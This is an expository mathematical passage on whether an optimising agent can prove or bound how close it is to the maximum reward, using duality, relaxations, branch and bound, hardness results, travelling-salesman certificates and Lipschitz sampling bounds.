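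In the earlier five-point graph, with its triangle and separate pair, the origin is not a local maximum when $t = 2$. Setting the three triangle variables to 1/3 gives $x^\top A x = 2/3$ and a reward of $2 \times 2/3 - 1 = 1/3$. If the agent sets them to 1/300, it earns 1/30,000, which is more than the 0 it earns at the origin. When $t = 3$, setting them to 1/3 gives a reward of $3 \times 2/3 - 2 = 0$. No choice earns more, so the origin is a local maximum.

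With $t = 2$, an agent at the origin loses reward if it raises one variable and never gains if it raises two. To gain reward, it has to raise all three triangle variables together. In general, the agent gains only if the variables it raises include a clique of at least $t + 1$ points.

This test is hard because the variables cannot be negative. Without that constraint, the agent could compute the eigenvalues of the matrix to check whether the reward curves upwards in any direction, which takes about $n^3$ steps. In the example with $t = 3$, the reward curves upwards towards $(1, 1, 1, -\tfrac32, -\tfrac32)$, where it is 31.5. But that point has negative entries, so the agent cannot go there, and the reward does not rise in any direction the agent can take. A matrix $D$ is *copositive* if $x^\top D x \ge 0$ for every $x$ without negative entries. The origin is a local maximum of $g$ exactly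 when $t(J - A) - J$ is copositive, so testing for copositivity is NP-hard.

Bomze's *Copositivity for second-order optimality conditions in general smooth optimization problems* gives necessary and sufficient copositivity conditions for local and for global optimality in quadratic programs. These conditions provide an exact test of whether an agent has reached the maximum in such problems, but the agent may be unable to carry out the test in a reasonable time.

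The same difficulty arises without constraints. If we replace each $x_i$ by a square $u_i^2$, the agent can choose any numbers $u_i$, and the reward becomes a polynomial of degree four. At the origin all its first and second derivatives are zero, so the usual calculus test is inconclusive. On non-convex problems, standard algorithms may reach a point that satisfies the usual first-order conditions but is not a local optimum, and checking whether it is one can be hard. Murty and Kabadi note that many textbooks give the impression that these algorithms converge to a local optimum.

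A quadratic reward over an unbounded region may have no local maximum. Ahmadi and Zhang showed that if there were always a short certificate that a local maximum exists when one does, NP would equal coNP. So unless NP equals coNP, a local maximum is not always a short certificate of its own existence, and an agent shown the right point might have no quick way to confirm it.

### When no algorithm can check

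For tours and cliques, an agent with unlimited time could compare every choice. For some other rewards, even that agent cannot always verify a maximum. Suppose the agent picks a whole number $n$ and earns 1 if a given program halts within $n$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The agent can always work out the reward for a particular $n$ by running the program for $n$ steps, and it knows that the reward cannot exceed 1.

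Suppose the agent has tried a million steps and earned 0. It can earn more if and only if the program eventually halts. Deciding whether a program halts is the *halting problem*, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve it for every program.

Suppose an algorithm $H$ could always determine whether a program halts on a given input. We could then write a program $D$ that reads the text of any program and uses $H$ to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. $D$ runs forever if the answer is yes and halts if it is no. When $D$ is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of $H$'s answer, so $H$ is wrong about $D$.

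An agent that earns 0 may already have the maximum, since every choice earns 0 if the program never halts. The agent can prove that some programs never halt, such as one that is an obvious endless loop. But no system of finite, checkable certificates can cover every program that never halts. If one did, the agent could alternate between running the program for another step and checking another possible certificate. One of the two would eventually settle whether the program halts, so the agent would have solved the halting problem. Unlike the argument about NP and coNP, this argument does not rely on an unproved assumption, and its conclusion holds however fast the computer is.

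Achille and Soatto do not prove their remark about undecidability. The halting example proves it for rewards that an agent can compute at every choice. The proof requires infinitely many choices. If $n$ could be at most a million, the agent would pick a million and know that it had done as well as possible.

A problem with infinitely many choices can still be decidable. Liberti (2019), in *Undecidability and Hardness in Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programming*, contrasts polynomial conditions on real numbers with those on whole numbers. Tarski's algorithm of 1948 decides whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. An agent whose reward is a polynomial in real variables can therefore determine, given enough time, whether any choice earns more than its current one. No algorithm can do this in every case when the variables are whole numbers.

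In 1987, Murty and Kabadi wrote Fermat's last theorem as an optimisation problem with four variables $x$, $y$, $z$ and $n$, which shows that a question about a maximum can be as hard as a famous theorem. With the sign changed so that higher is better, the reward is minus the square of $x^n + y^n - z^n$, minus a penalty for values that are not whole numbers. A counterexample to the theorem would earn 0, and every other choice earns less. Anyone could calculate the reward of a given choice, but nobody knew at the time whether any choice earned 0. Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s that none does.

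### Linear programs have exact certificates

A large number of alternatives does not by itself make a maximum hard to confirm. Papadimitriou and Steiglitz describe a scheduling problem in which an agent has 20 hours on a machine and can run either one 20-hour job or 20 of 40 one-hour jobs. Each job has its own non-negative reward. There are about 138 billion ways to choose the short jobs, but to check whether the long job is best, the agent only has to add up the 20 highest rewards among the short jobs and compare the sum with the long job's reward.

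Linear programs, in which the reward and the constraints are all linear, have quick certificates in every case where a maximum exists. Suppose a bakery earns 3 for each batch of bread and 5 for each batch of cakes. If it bakes $x$ batches of bread and $y$ of cakes, it needs $x + y$ hours of oven time, of which it has 10, and $x + 3y$ hours of labour, of which it has 18. Six batches of bread and four of cakes use up both and earn 38. To prove that no plan earns more, double the oven constraint and add the labour constraint:

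$$2(x + y) + (x + 3y) = 3x + 5y \le 2 \times 10 + 18 = 38.$$

The left side equals the reward, so no plan can earn more than 38, even one that includes fractions of a batch. The multipliers 2 and 1 are the certificate for this bound.

The general case works in the same way. Let the agent maximise $c^\top x$ subject to $Ax \le b$ and $x \ge 0$, where $A$ now holds the coefficients of the constraints. A *dual solution* is a list of non-negative multipliers $y$, one for each constraint, with $A^\top y \ge c$. For every allowed choice $x$,

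$$c^\top x \le y^\top A x \le y^\top b.$$

Any dual solution therefore gives an upper bound of $y^\top b$. The duality theorem guarantees that whenever a linear program has a maximum, some dual solution gives a bound equal to it. The agent can check that solution with about one multiplication for each number in the problem.

Since the duality theorem of the late 1940s, people have been able to quickly check a claimed maximum of a linear program if they have the right multipliers. No algorithm was proven to find the maximum in polynomial time until Khachiyan's in 1979. Multipliers can also provide upper bounds for quadratic rewards that curve upwards, but even the best of these bounds may lie above the maximum, so an agent that has reached the maximum may still be unable to prove it.

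## Can the remaining improvement at least be bounded?

An agent that cannot prove it has reached the maximum reward may still be able to prove that it is close, and that further search is not worth the effort. To do this, it needs an upper bound that is close to the maximum. An agent that has the formula for its reward can compute an upper bound by several general methods, but for some problems that bound is far above the maximum.

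### Relaxation

The bounds for the Swedish tour came from a *relaxation*, an easier problem whose maximum is at least as high as the original's. The agent can create one by allowing more choices, as the researchers did, or by raising the rewards of existing choices.

In the *maximum cut* problem, for example, the agent divides the points of a graph into two groups and earns a reward of 1 for each link between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard in general. Suppose the graph is a ring of five points, each linked to its two neighbours. If the agent puts points 1 and 3 in one group and 2, 4 and 5 in the other, it cuts four of the five links. No division cuts all five, because a walk once round the ring would then switch groups five times and return to its starting point in the other group, which is impossible. That argument doesn't help much with a tangled graph of 1,000 points,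 but a relaxation does.

Label each point $i$ with a number $y_i$, which is 1 for one group and −1 for the other. The reward is then

$$\sum_{\text{links } ij} \frac{1 - y_i y_j}{2},$$

since a link contributes 1 if its ends have different labels and 0 otherwise. In 1995, Goemans and Williamson, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, relaxed this problem by replacing each label with an arrow of length 1, which may point in any direction in a space of up to $n$ dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows takes the place of the product $y_i y_j$. The labels 1 and −1 correspond to two arrows pointing in opposite directions, so every division of the points is still available. The relaxed problem is a *semidefinite program*, a generalisation of a linear program that known algorithms solve to any desired accuracy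 in polynomial time.

For the ring, the best arrangement puts all five arrows in a plane, with 144 degrees between neighbours. Each link contributes $(1 - \cos 144°)/2$, or about 0.9045, and the total is

$$\frac{25 + 5\sqrt{5}}{8} \approx 4.52.$$

So no division cuts more than 4.52 links. Since a division can only cut a whole number of links, none cuts more than 4, and the agent has proof that its division is the best.

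Rounding the bound down does not always give the true maximum. For a graph made of two separate rings of five nodes, the relaxation gives an upper bound of about 9.05, which rounds down to 9, but the best division cuts 8 links. An agent that cuts 8 links could not rule out 9 from this bound alone.

### Weak duality

The bound of 4.52 depends on knowing that no arrangement of arrows does better. The agent can prove this with multipliers, much as the bakery proved that it could not earn more than 38. Let $A$ be the adjacency matrix of the graph and $m$ the number of links. The number of links cut is $m/2 - y^\top A y/4$. Now choose a number $\gamma_i$ for each point so that

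$$z^\top A z + \sum_i \gamma_i z_i^2 \ge 0$$

for every list of numbers $z$. The labels satisfy $y_i^2 = 1$, so putting $z = y$ shows that $-y^\top A y$ is at most the sum of the $\gamma_i$. Therefore

$$\text{links cut} \le \frac{m}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_i \gamma_i.$$

For the ring, setting every $\gamma_i$ to 1.62 satisfies the condition, because the smallest eigenvalue of $A$ is about −1.618. The bound is $2.5 + 5 \times 1.62/4 = 4.525$, which again rules out 5. If the agent used 2 instead of 1.62, the condition would still hold, but the bound would be 5 and so would not rule out 5.

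*Weak duality* means that every valid list of multipliers gives an upper bound, not just the best one. An agent can therefore stop searching at any time and still have a valid bound. For the maximum cut problem, Goemans and Williamson note that the best multipliers give exactly the maximum of the relaxation. No multipliers can bring the bound lower, so the ring's bound never falls to 4 without the rounding.

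### How good is the bound for cuts?

Goemans and Williamson also showed how to turn the arrows back into a division. The agent cuts the space in half at random through the origin, and the arrows on one side form one group. If the angle between two arrows is $\theta$, the cut separates them with probability $\theta/\pi$, and their link contributes $(1 - \cos\theta)/2$ to the relaxation. The ratio of the probability to the contribution is smallest at about 134 degrees, where it is just over 0.87856. The average number of links cut is therefore at least 0.87856 times the upper bound. In the ring, the cut separates two neighbours with probability 144/180, or 0.8, so it cuts $5 \times 0.8 = 4$ links on average, which is the maximum.

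This result holds for every graph, including those whose links have different non-negative weights. An agent whose division reaches 0.87856 times the bound knows that no other division can earn more than about 14% above its own. For nearly twenty years before this result, the best such factor was a half. Assigning points by coin flips cuts half the links on average, and the upper bound used for comparison was the total number of links.

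The gap between the division found and the upper bound is usually smaller than the guarantee allows. On random graphs with 50 to 200 points, Goemans and Williamson tried 50 random divisions per graph, and the best was usually within 4% of the upper bound and never more than 9% below it. They also tested ten graphs built from travelling salesman problems. In five, the division matched the bound, which proved it optimal. For the other five, they proved optimality using extra information from the multipliers.

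Goemans and Williamson cite a result that a factor above 83/84 would imply P = NP. George, Louis and Paul (2025) discuss a stronger limit in *Triangles Improve 0.878 Approximation for Maxcut*. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method has a better factor than 0.87856 for graphs in general. The conjecture is unproved and concerns how hard it is to approximate a certain type of constraint puzzle.

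### Branch and bound

If a relaxation leaves a gap, the agent can split the problem into parts and bound each part separately. Suppose a van can carry 10 kg. Parcel A weighs 6 kg and earns 13, while parcels B and C weigh 5 kg and earn 10 each. The agent has loaded B and C, which earn 20 together. If it could take fractions of parcels, the best load would be all of A and four fifths of B, which earns 21, so the agent can improve its reward by at most 1.

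To close it, the agent can split the loads into three parts:

| Loads | Best reward if fractions are allowed |
|---|---|
| With B | 20.83 |
| With C but without B | 20.83 |
| With neither B nor C | 13 |

Every load belongs to one of these parts, and the rewards are whole numbers, so no load earns more than 20.

This method is called *branch and bound*. The agent keeps a list of parts that together contain every choice, and computes an upper bound for each. It discards any part whose bound is no higher than its best reward so far, and splits the others further. The larger of that reward and the highest bound on the list is always an upper bound for the whole problem, so an agent that runs out of time still knows how large its gap can be. However, the list may grow very long, since with 100 yes-or-no decisions there are $2^{100}$ possible parts.

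The agent can also split the range of a continuous variable. Suppose the reward contains $x^2$ and is otherwise concave. On an interval from $\alpha$ to $\beta$, the agent can replace $x^2$ with the straight line that meets it at both ends. This line is never below $x^2$ and exceeds it by at most $(\beta - \alpha)^2/4$. The new reward is concave, so the agent can find its maximum. If $x$ runs from −1 to 2, the line exceeds $x^2$ by up to 2.25. Splitting the range in half reduces this maximum error to about 0.56, and splitting it into 15 equal intervals reduces it to 0.01.

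Both examples assume that the agent has an allowed choice to compare with the bound. Schwarze, Stein and colleagues (2025) point out in *The improvement function in branch-and-bound methods for complete global optimization* that finding one may be as difficult as solving the whole problem if the constraints are curved. Some methods accept choices that nearly satisfy the constraints, but such a choice may earn far more reward than any allowed one.

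### Some quadratic programs have no good bound that is quick to find

Relaxation and branch and bound always produce some upper bound, but we would like to know whether a fast method can guarantee a good one. To answer this, we need a way to measure how good a bound is. Suppose the rewards in a problem run from 0 to 100 and the agent has earned 50. If we add a million to every reward, the agent is within 0.005% of the maximum, although its choice is no better than before. Bellare and Rogaway therefore measure error as a share of the range between the lowest and highest reward. An estimate $E$ of the maximum has error at most $\mu$ if

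$$|E - f_{\max}| \le \mu\,(f_{\max} - f_{\min}).$$

An error of 0 means that the estimate is exact. An error of 1 is easy to achieve, since the reward of any allowed choice can be used as the estimate.

Bellare and Rogaway proved that for any constant $\mu$ below 1/3, a polynomial-time algorithm that always estimates the maximum of a quadratic program to within $\mu$ would imply P = NP. This holds even if the algorithm doesn't have to find a choice that achieves the maximum. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the agent's remaining improvement to within, say, 30% of the range of possible rewards.

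Their proof uses a game for two players who cannot communicate. A referee picks a random pair of questions about a logical formula and sends one to each player. The players win if the referee accepts their answers under a fixed rule. Earlier work had shown how to design the game so that the players can always win if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, but win with probability less than, say, 0.51 if none does.

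The agent chooses the probability with which each player gives each answer to each question. The chance of winning is a sum of products of two probabilities, one from each player, so the reward is quadratic. The only constraints are that no probability is negative and that the probabilities for each question add up to 1. The maximum is 1 if the formula can be satisfied and below 0.51 if it cannot. An estimate within 30% of the maximum would be at least 0.7 in the first case and below 0.67 in the second, so it would settle whether the formula can be satisfied, which is NP-hard.

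An agent that earns 0.5 in such a game may be less than 0.01 short of the maximum, or the maximum may be 1. An upper bound below 1 would rule out the second case. But if a fast method could find such a bound for every unsatisfiable formula, P would equal NP. Someone else could instead give the agent a certificate of the bound, but if every unsatisfiable formula had a short certificate, NP would equal coNP.

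Guarantees with larger errors are probably out of reach too. Bellare and Rogaway showed that if a polynomial-time method could guarantee certain errors that approach 1 as the number of variables $n$ grows, every problem in NP could be solved in *quasi-polynomial* time. This is at most $n^{\log^c n}$ for some constant $c$, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. The best general guarantee they cite, due to Vavasis, has an error of $1 - k/n^2$ for some constant $k$. With many variables, this is hardly better than making an arbitrary choice. For polynomials of higher degree, Bellare and Rogaway proved that for some constant $\delta > 0$, no polynomial-time method can guarantee even an error of $1 - n^{-\delta}$ unless P = NP.

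### Some hard problems have small gaps

Other quadratic programs are just as hard to solve exactly, but the agent can still bound its gap. In the Motzkin–Straus program, which turns cliques into a quadratic reward, the maximum is always below 1. If an agent spreads its weight evenly over 100 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, it earns 0.99, so its gap is less than 0.01 even if the largest group of mutual friends has 300 or 3,000 members.

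Immanuel Bomze and Etienne de Klerk proved in 2002 that an agent can approximate any quadratic reward $x^\top Q x$ as closely as it wishes in polynomial time, if its choices are non-negative weights that add up to 1. One way is to try every weighting whose weights are multiples of $1/m$. To see how good the best of these must be, let $x^*$ be the weighting with the highest reward. Draw $m$ points independently, using $x^*$ as the probabilities, and give a point weight $1/m$ each time it comes up. The average reward of the resulting weighting is

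$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{m}\right) f(x^*) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_i x_i^*\, Q_{ii}.$$

The second term appears because, when we multiply out the reward, one in every $m$ pairs of draws matches a draw with itself. Since $Q_{ii}$ is the reward for putting all the weight on point $i$, it is at least the minimum reward. Some weighting produced by the draws must do at least as well as their average, so the best such weighting falls short of the maximum by at most $1/m$ of the range between the minimum and maximum rewards.

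In the earlier graph with a triangle and a separate pair, there are 1,001 ways to weight the five points in tenths. The best puts 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the triangle and gives a reward of 0.66. Because every $Q_{ii}$ is 0, 0.9 times the maximum is at most 0.66, so the maximum is between 0.66 and 0.734. By the Motzkin–Straus theorem, the maximum must be one of the numbers 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. Only 2/3 is in that range, so the agent can conclude that the maximum is 2/3 and that no clique has more than three points.

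For large cliques, the possible maxima are so close together that the agent would need a very fine grid. For any fixed $m$, the number of weightings is at most $n^m$, which is polynomial in $n$ but can still be very large. With 1,000 points and weights in tenths, there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ weightings.

Vavasis found another class of quadratic programs that are easy to approximate, those with a fixed number of positive eigenvalues. His algorithm comes within any chosen share $\epsilon$ of the range, in time that is polynomial in the size of the program and $1/\epsilon$ but exponential in the number of positive eigenvalues. An agent can therefore quickly get within 1% of the range on a quadratic program with a single positive eigenvalue, even though solving such programs exactly is NP-hard. In the clique construction by Pardalos and Vavasis, the range is so large that getting within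 1% of it gives no information about the clique. Unless P = NP, the two-player games must involve more and more positive eigenvalues as they grow, because otherwise Vavasis's algorithm would solve them in polynomial time.

Whether the agent can bound its gap depends on the type of problem, and sometimes on the units in which the agent measures success. It cannot tell from NP-hardness alone.

### Are the hard cases rare?

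NP-hardness and the approximation results concern the worst case, and there is good evidence that an agent may rarely meet a problem this difficult. Minarchenko and Khamisov (2020), in *On minimization of a quadratic function with one negative eigenvalue*, tested branch and bound on quadratic programs in which only one eigenvalue has the sign that makes them hard. On randomly generated problems with 50 to 1,500 variables, the method had to solve only 17 to 35 easier problems, and this number hardly grew with size. On problems built with the clique construction, however, the number rose from 31 for a graph of three points to 2,291 for a graph of twelve.

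The travelling salesman problem provides the most impressive examples. To find a lower bound on the length of every tour, researchers give each link between two cities a number from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the tour uses it. They then solve a linear program that minimises the total length while requiring the numbers on the links at each city to add up to 2. The solution may consist of several separate loops, so they also require the numbers on the links between any group of cities and the rest to add up to at least 2. The solution may still contain fractions, so they add other constraints that every tour satisfies. Each added constraint can raise the lower bound. If progress becomes too slow, they turn to branch and bound.

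In 1954, Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson used a linear program to prove that a tour of 49 American cities was optimal, and the proof was short enough to check by hand. The proof for a chip-design tour of 85,900 points took about 136 years of processor time, spread over many machines between February 2005 and April 2006, according to the University of Waterloo's *CPU Time Used in the Solution of pla85900*.

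*Certification of an optimal TSP tour through 85,900 cities* (Applegate, Bixby and colleagues, 2009) later provided a certificate that others can check. The tour is 142,382,641 units long. A linear program shows that no tour is shorter than about 142,381,678, which leaves a gap of less than 0.001%. The program's multipliers also show how much this bound would rise if a tour had to use a particular link. If the raised bound exceeds the length of the known tour, no better tour uses that link. This test removed all but 265,259 of the 3.7 billion links.

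To close the remaining gap, the certificate includes a branch-and-bound tree that divides the possible tours so that each belongs to exactly one final part. Multipliers for each part prove that none of its tours is shorter than the known one. Checking the whole proof took 569 hours on one processor, about 1/2,000 of the time needed to find it. Nearly all of the checking time went into confirming 826 unusual constraints, while checking the bounds for the final parts took 70 seconds.

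Researchers have since solved other large problems based on road maps. The University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation* gives these figures, in which the processor times are rough estimates:

| Stops | Year solved | Parts in the search | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,603 historic sites in the United States | 2016 | 830,505 | 231 years |
| 49,687 pubs in the United Kingdom | 2018 | 557,271 | 250 years |
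| 57,912 monuments in the Netherlands | 2021 | 386,025 | 97 years |
| 40,426 shops in Japan | 2024 | 113,651 | 43 years |
| 81,998 bars in South Korea | 2025 | 2,121 | 44 years |

Helsgaun found the optimal Korean tour in December 2024, the day after he received the data. Proving it optimal took until March 2025. The researchers had spent more time improving the bound for each part, which may explain why the search was so small, but they say they may also have been lucky with this example.

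For still larger problems, researchers have bounds but no proof of optimality. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* covers 1,904,711 places. In October 2025, Yuichi Nagata found a tour of 7,515,755,912 metres, 44 metres shorter than the previous record. The lower bound, which dates from June 2007, is 7,512,218,268 metres. Nagata's tour is therefore at most 0.0471%, or 3,538 kilometres, longer than the shortest possible tour. Nobody knows how much of that gap a better tour could save and how much is due to a weak bound. For a tour of stars, two and a half years of computation showed that no tour is more than 213.4 parsecs shorter than the best one known. The University of Waterloo compares this to knowing that a drive from New York to Los Angeles is within half a city block of the shortest route.

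There may also be a guarantee for all travelling salesman problems in which a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct link. Researchers have long conjectured that the shortest tour is then never more than 4/3 times the bound from the basic linear program. Cook, Hougardy and Petrich (2026), in *Extending Exact Integrality Gap Computations for the Metric TSP*, confirmed earlier calculations supporting this for up to ten cities. They also found that the published lists needed for checking eleven and twelve cities were incomplete.

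### What the proofs require

These successes show that NP-hardness is no reason for an agent to give up on finding a bound, since it can still try a branch-and-bound search. But a bound may not be available for an arbitrary reward, because the proofs rely on information and structure that the agent may not have.

The researchers had a complete description of the problem. For the Korean tour, they first estimated the walking time between every pair of bars, a table of 3,361,795,003 numbers. An upper bound on the reward has to account for every link that a better tour might use, while a good tour requires only some good links. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* states that the tour is optimal for these estimated times. The proof does not rule out a shorter real tour that uses a footpath missing from the map.

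The length of a tour also has a simple formula, the sum of the lengths of its links. Over several decades, mathematicians have discovered many kinds of constraints that every tour satisfies. The linear program for the 85,900 points contains 18,312 of these constraints, and Applegate and colleagues could match 17,135 of them to known types. An agent that earns reward for writing a popular novel has no such list of constraints, and would struggle even to write the reward as a formula. It could use the number of people in the world as an upper bound on the number of readers, but it would learn little from this about how much its current draft could improve.

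The agent also can't assume that its problem resembles a random one. Minarchenko and Khamisov's random and clique problems had the same number of difficult eigenvalues, so the agent may have to run the search to find out which kind of problem it has.

All of this assumes that the agent can work with a formula for its reward. If it can only sample its reward, it needs some other guarantee, such as a limit on how quickly the reward can change between samples. If it has to choose a whole policy, it needs knowledge of how its environment responds to its actions to get comparable bounds.

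## What can an agent conclude if it can only sample the reward?

An agent with a black-box reward has no formula from which to derive an upper bound. No finite number of samples can establish that bound unless the agent knows something else about the reward function.

### A peak between the samples

Take the two-peak function $f(x) = -3x^4 + 4x^3 + 12x^2$ again, and let the agent choose any $x$ from −1 to 2. It tries −1, 1 and 2, and earns 5, 13 and 32. The last of these is the global maximum. Now compare

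$$g(x) = f(x) + 250\,(x+1)^2(x-1)^2(x-2)^2.$$

The added term is zero at all three sampled points, so the agent would have earned the same rewards from $g$. But at $x = 0$ the term equals 1,000, and so does $g$. Measuring the slope at each sample would not reveal the difference, because the slope of the added term is zero there too. We can make the hidden peak as high as we like by replacing 250 with a larger number.

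A sample at $x = 0$ would expose this particular $g$, but we could then add a factor of $x^2$ and hide a peak somewhere else. We can also confine the change to a tiny interval between two neighbouring samples. *Minimization by Random Search Techniques* (Solis and Wets, 1981) cites Dixon for the general version of this argument. However many samples the agent takes, some region remains unsampled, and a smooth function that fits all the results can have its optimum there. The paper concludes that the search for a good stopping criterion "seems doomed to fail".

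The agent's conclusions can depend only on what it has observed, so it must draw the same conclusions whether the reward function is $f$ or $g$. If it announces after three samples that 32 is the maximum, it will be wrong if the function is $g$, although it would be right for $f$. An agent that must never be wrong can therefore never announce that it has reached the maximum, even when it has.

If the reward is discontinuous, even endless sampling may not find its maximum. One of Solis and Wets's examples, with the sign changed, is a reward of $-x^2$ everywhere except at $x = 1$, where it is 10. An agent that draws numbers at random will almost surely never draw exactly 1. Devroye and Krzyzak (2002) give a similar example, in which the function differs from its usual value at only a few unknown points. This problem does not arise with a continuous reward, because choices close enough to the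 best one earn nearly as much.

### Methods that converge without being able to announce it

For a continuous reward, even random guessing eventually gets close to the maximum. Suppose a share $m$ of the allowed choices earns within some small tolerance of the maximum. The probability that $k$ independent random draws all miss this share is $(1-m)^k$, which shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. Solis and Wets prove that a broad family of random methods converges, as long as the probability of forever missing any region with positive volume is zero.

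To have a 95% chance of success, the agent needs 299 draws if $m$ is 1%, but about 3 million if $m$ is one in a million. If it knew a lower bound on $m$, it could calculate when to stop, but Solis and Wets observe that we seldom know one when we resort to random search.

In *Global Optimization Requires Global Information*, Baritompa and Stephens (1996) determined what any method of this kind can achieve if it runs forever. They call information *local* if it depends only on how the function behaves at and immediately around the sampled points. Rewards, slopes and anything computed from them are local. A limit on the slope over the whole space and the number of local maxima are *global* information. Their theorems cover any class of continuous functions in which we can change a function's value at a point by any amount without altering it outside a small neighbourhood, such as the class of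 all smooth functions.

They distinguish two kinds of success. A method *sees* the global maximum if its samples include a best choice or come arbitrarily close to one. It *localises* the maximum if its samples eventually settle only around best choices.

If a deterministic method uses only local information, its samples come arbitrarily close to a global maximum of every function in the class if and only if, for every such function, they come arbitrarily close to every allowed choice. The proof again uses the hidden-peak argument. If the method never samples some region when it runs on $f$, we can add a higher peak there. The method then receives the same information, takes the same samples and misses the peak.

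Localising the global maxima is harder still, because every deterministic method of this kind fails to do so for some function. To avoid missing a global maximum on any function, the agent has to keep visiting the whole space, so it never settles in one place.

Randomness does not remove these limits. Baritompa and Stephens proved that a random method sees every global maximum with probability at least $p$ only if, on every function, it comes arbitrarily close to each allowed choice with probability at least $p$. They also showed that every random method has functions on which its chance of localising the maximum is arbitrarily small. The same is true of seeing the maximum if the method stops after finitely many samples. Lovison (2012) extended the theory to agents that pursue several objectives at once.

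Some methods seem to escape these results because they implicitly rely on global information. *Simulated annealing*, for example, is a random search that sometimes accepts a worse choice, but does so less often over time according to a "cooling schedule". It localises the maximum if the schedule is slow enough, but how slow it must be depends on the depth of the function's traps, which is global information. Baritompa and Stephens conclude that attempts to set the schedule from samples taken before or during the search will fail on some functions.

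Neumaier (2004), in *Complete search in continuous global optimization and constraint satisfaction*, surveys methods that provably find all solutions. In a set of slides, Neumaier sorts optimisation methods by what they can guarantee:

| Class | Guarantee |
|---|---|
| Incomplete | None, since the method relies on rules of thumb |
| Asymptotically complete | Reaches a global optimum if it runs forever, but has no means of knowing when it has found one |
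| Complete | Knows after a finite time that it is within a chosen tolerance of a global optimum, assuming exact arithmetic |
| Rigorous | The same as complete, with rounding errors under control |

Repeatedly climbing from random starting points is asymptotically complete. An incomplete method may still do well in practice. Neumaier's slides report a test of MINOS, a program that searches for local optima, on 80 problems with 10 to 99 variables. It found the global optimum in 56 problems and missed it in 24, but a user could not have told from MINOS alone which problems it had solved correctly.

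### A limit on how fast the reward can change

A sampling agent can become complete if it knows a limit on how steeply its reward can rise. This limit is a number $L$ such that the rewards of any two choices differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. A reward function with such a limit is called *Lipschitz*, and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant.

On the range from −1 to 2, the slope of $f$ is never steeper than 26. If the agent knows this, it can bound the reward between two samples. Let the samples be a distance $h$ apart and earn $R_1$ and $R_2$. The reward can rise by at most $L$ per unit from either end, and the two rising lines meet at a height of

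$$\frac{R_1 + R_2}{2} + \frac{Lh}{2}.$$

Between 1 and 2 this gives $22.5 + 13 = 35.5$, and between −1 and 1 it gives $9 + 26 = 35$. The maximum is at most 35.5, so after three samples an agent that has earned 32 knows that its optimality gap is at most 3.5. The function $g$ is no longer possible, since it would have to rise far too steeply to reach 1,000.

The agent cannot get $L$ from the samples. The steepest slope between neighbouring samples is 19, from 13 at $x = 1$ to 32 at $x = 2$. If the agent used 19 as its limit, the two bounds would be 32 and 28, and it would conclude that it had reached the maximum. That happens to be true of $f$, but the agent would reach the same conclusion about $g$, because the steepest slope between samples is local information.

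Even if the agent knows $L$, it may need an enormous number of samples. Let each choice consist of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, and let the distance between two choices be the largest difference between their corresponding numbers. To prove that it is within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, the agent can divide each side of the space into $L/\epsilon$ equal parts, which gives $(L/\epsilon)^d$ small cubes, and take one sample in each. Every other choice in a cube is at most $\epsilon/L$ from that cube's sample, so its reward is at most $\epsilon$ higher than the sample's.

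If $L/\epsilon$ is 10 and $d$ is 10, this takes ten billion samples. At one sample per second, the agent would need 317 years. It needs fewer samples if it samples the centre of each cube, since the cubes can then be twice as wide. That leaves $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million samples, which takes 113 days. But with 20 variables instead of 10, even this coarser grid would take three million years.

Choosing the samples more cleverly cannot help in the worst case. Suppose every sample earns 0. Each sample rules out a reward above $\epsilon$ only within a distance of $\epsilon/L$, and the region within that distance is a cube with sides of $2\epsilon/L$. With fewer than $(L/2\epsilon)^d$ samples, these cubes have too little total volume to fill the space, so the reward could exceed $\epsilon$ in one of the gaps.

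### Finding the maximum and certifying it

A constant reward is the easiest function to maximise, because every choice is optimal, but it is the hardest to certify. Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2021), in *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates*, use this example to separate two tasks. An uncertified search need only recommend a choice within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, and on a constant function it succeeds with its first sample. A certified search must also give an upper bound on its optimality gap, and this bound must be correct for every function with the known limit $L$. Certifying a gap of at most $\epsilon$ on a constant function takes roughly $(L/\epsilon)^d$ samples, as many as the whole grid.

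Other functions are easier to certify. Suppose a sample earns $\Delta$ less than the best reward found so far. The reward would have to climb by $\Delta + \epsilon$ before it became a worthwhile improvement, so this sample rules out everything within a distance of $(\Delta + \epsilon)/L$. The agent can therefore space its samples widely where the reward is poor and needs a fine grid only where it is close to the best. Adding up the samples needed in each part of the space suggests a total proportional to

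$$\int \frac{dx}{(f_{\max} - f(x) + \epsilon)^d}.$$

Bachoc and colleagues proved that this integral gives the number of samples needed, up to constant factors and a logarithm, as long as $L$ is larger than the function's true steepest slope and the space has a reasonable shape. Hansen and colleagues obtained the upper bound for one variable in 1991 and wrote that extending it to several variables appeared difficult.

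Suppose the agent chooses $x$ between 0 and 1, with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a known limit of $L = 2$. The integral is 1,000 for a constant reward and about 12 for the reward $1 - |x - \tfrac12|$, which has a single sharp peak in the middle. These values match the sample counts only up to constant factors, but they show how much easier it is to certify a peak that stands out clearly.

The lower bound applies even to an algorithm designed with full knowledge of $f$. Such an algorithm can sample the maximum first, so it needs only one sample if it doesn't have to certify the result. But its certificates must also be correct for every other function with the same limit $L$, so it still has to take enough samples to rule out functions that resemble $f$ but have a higher peak.

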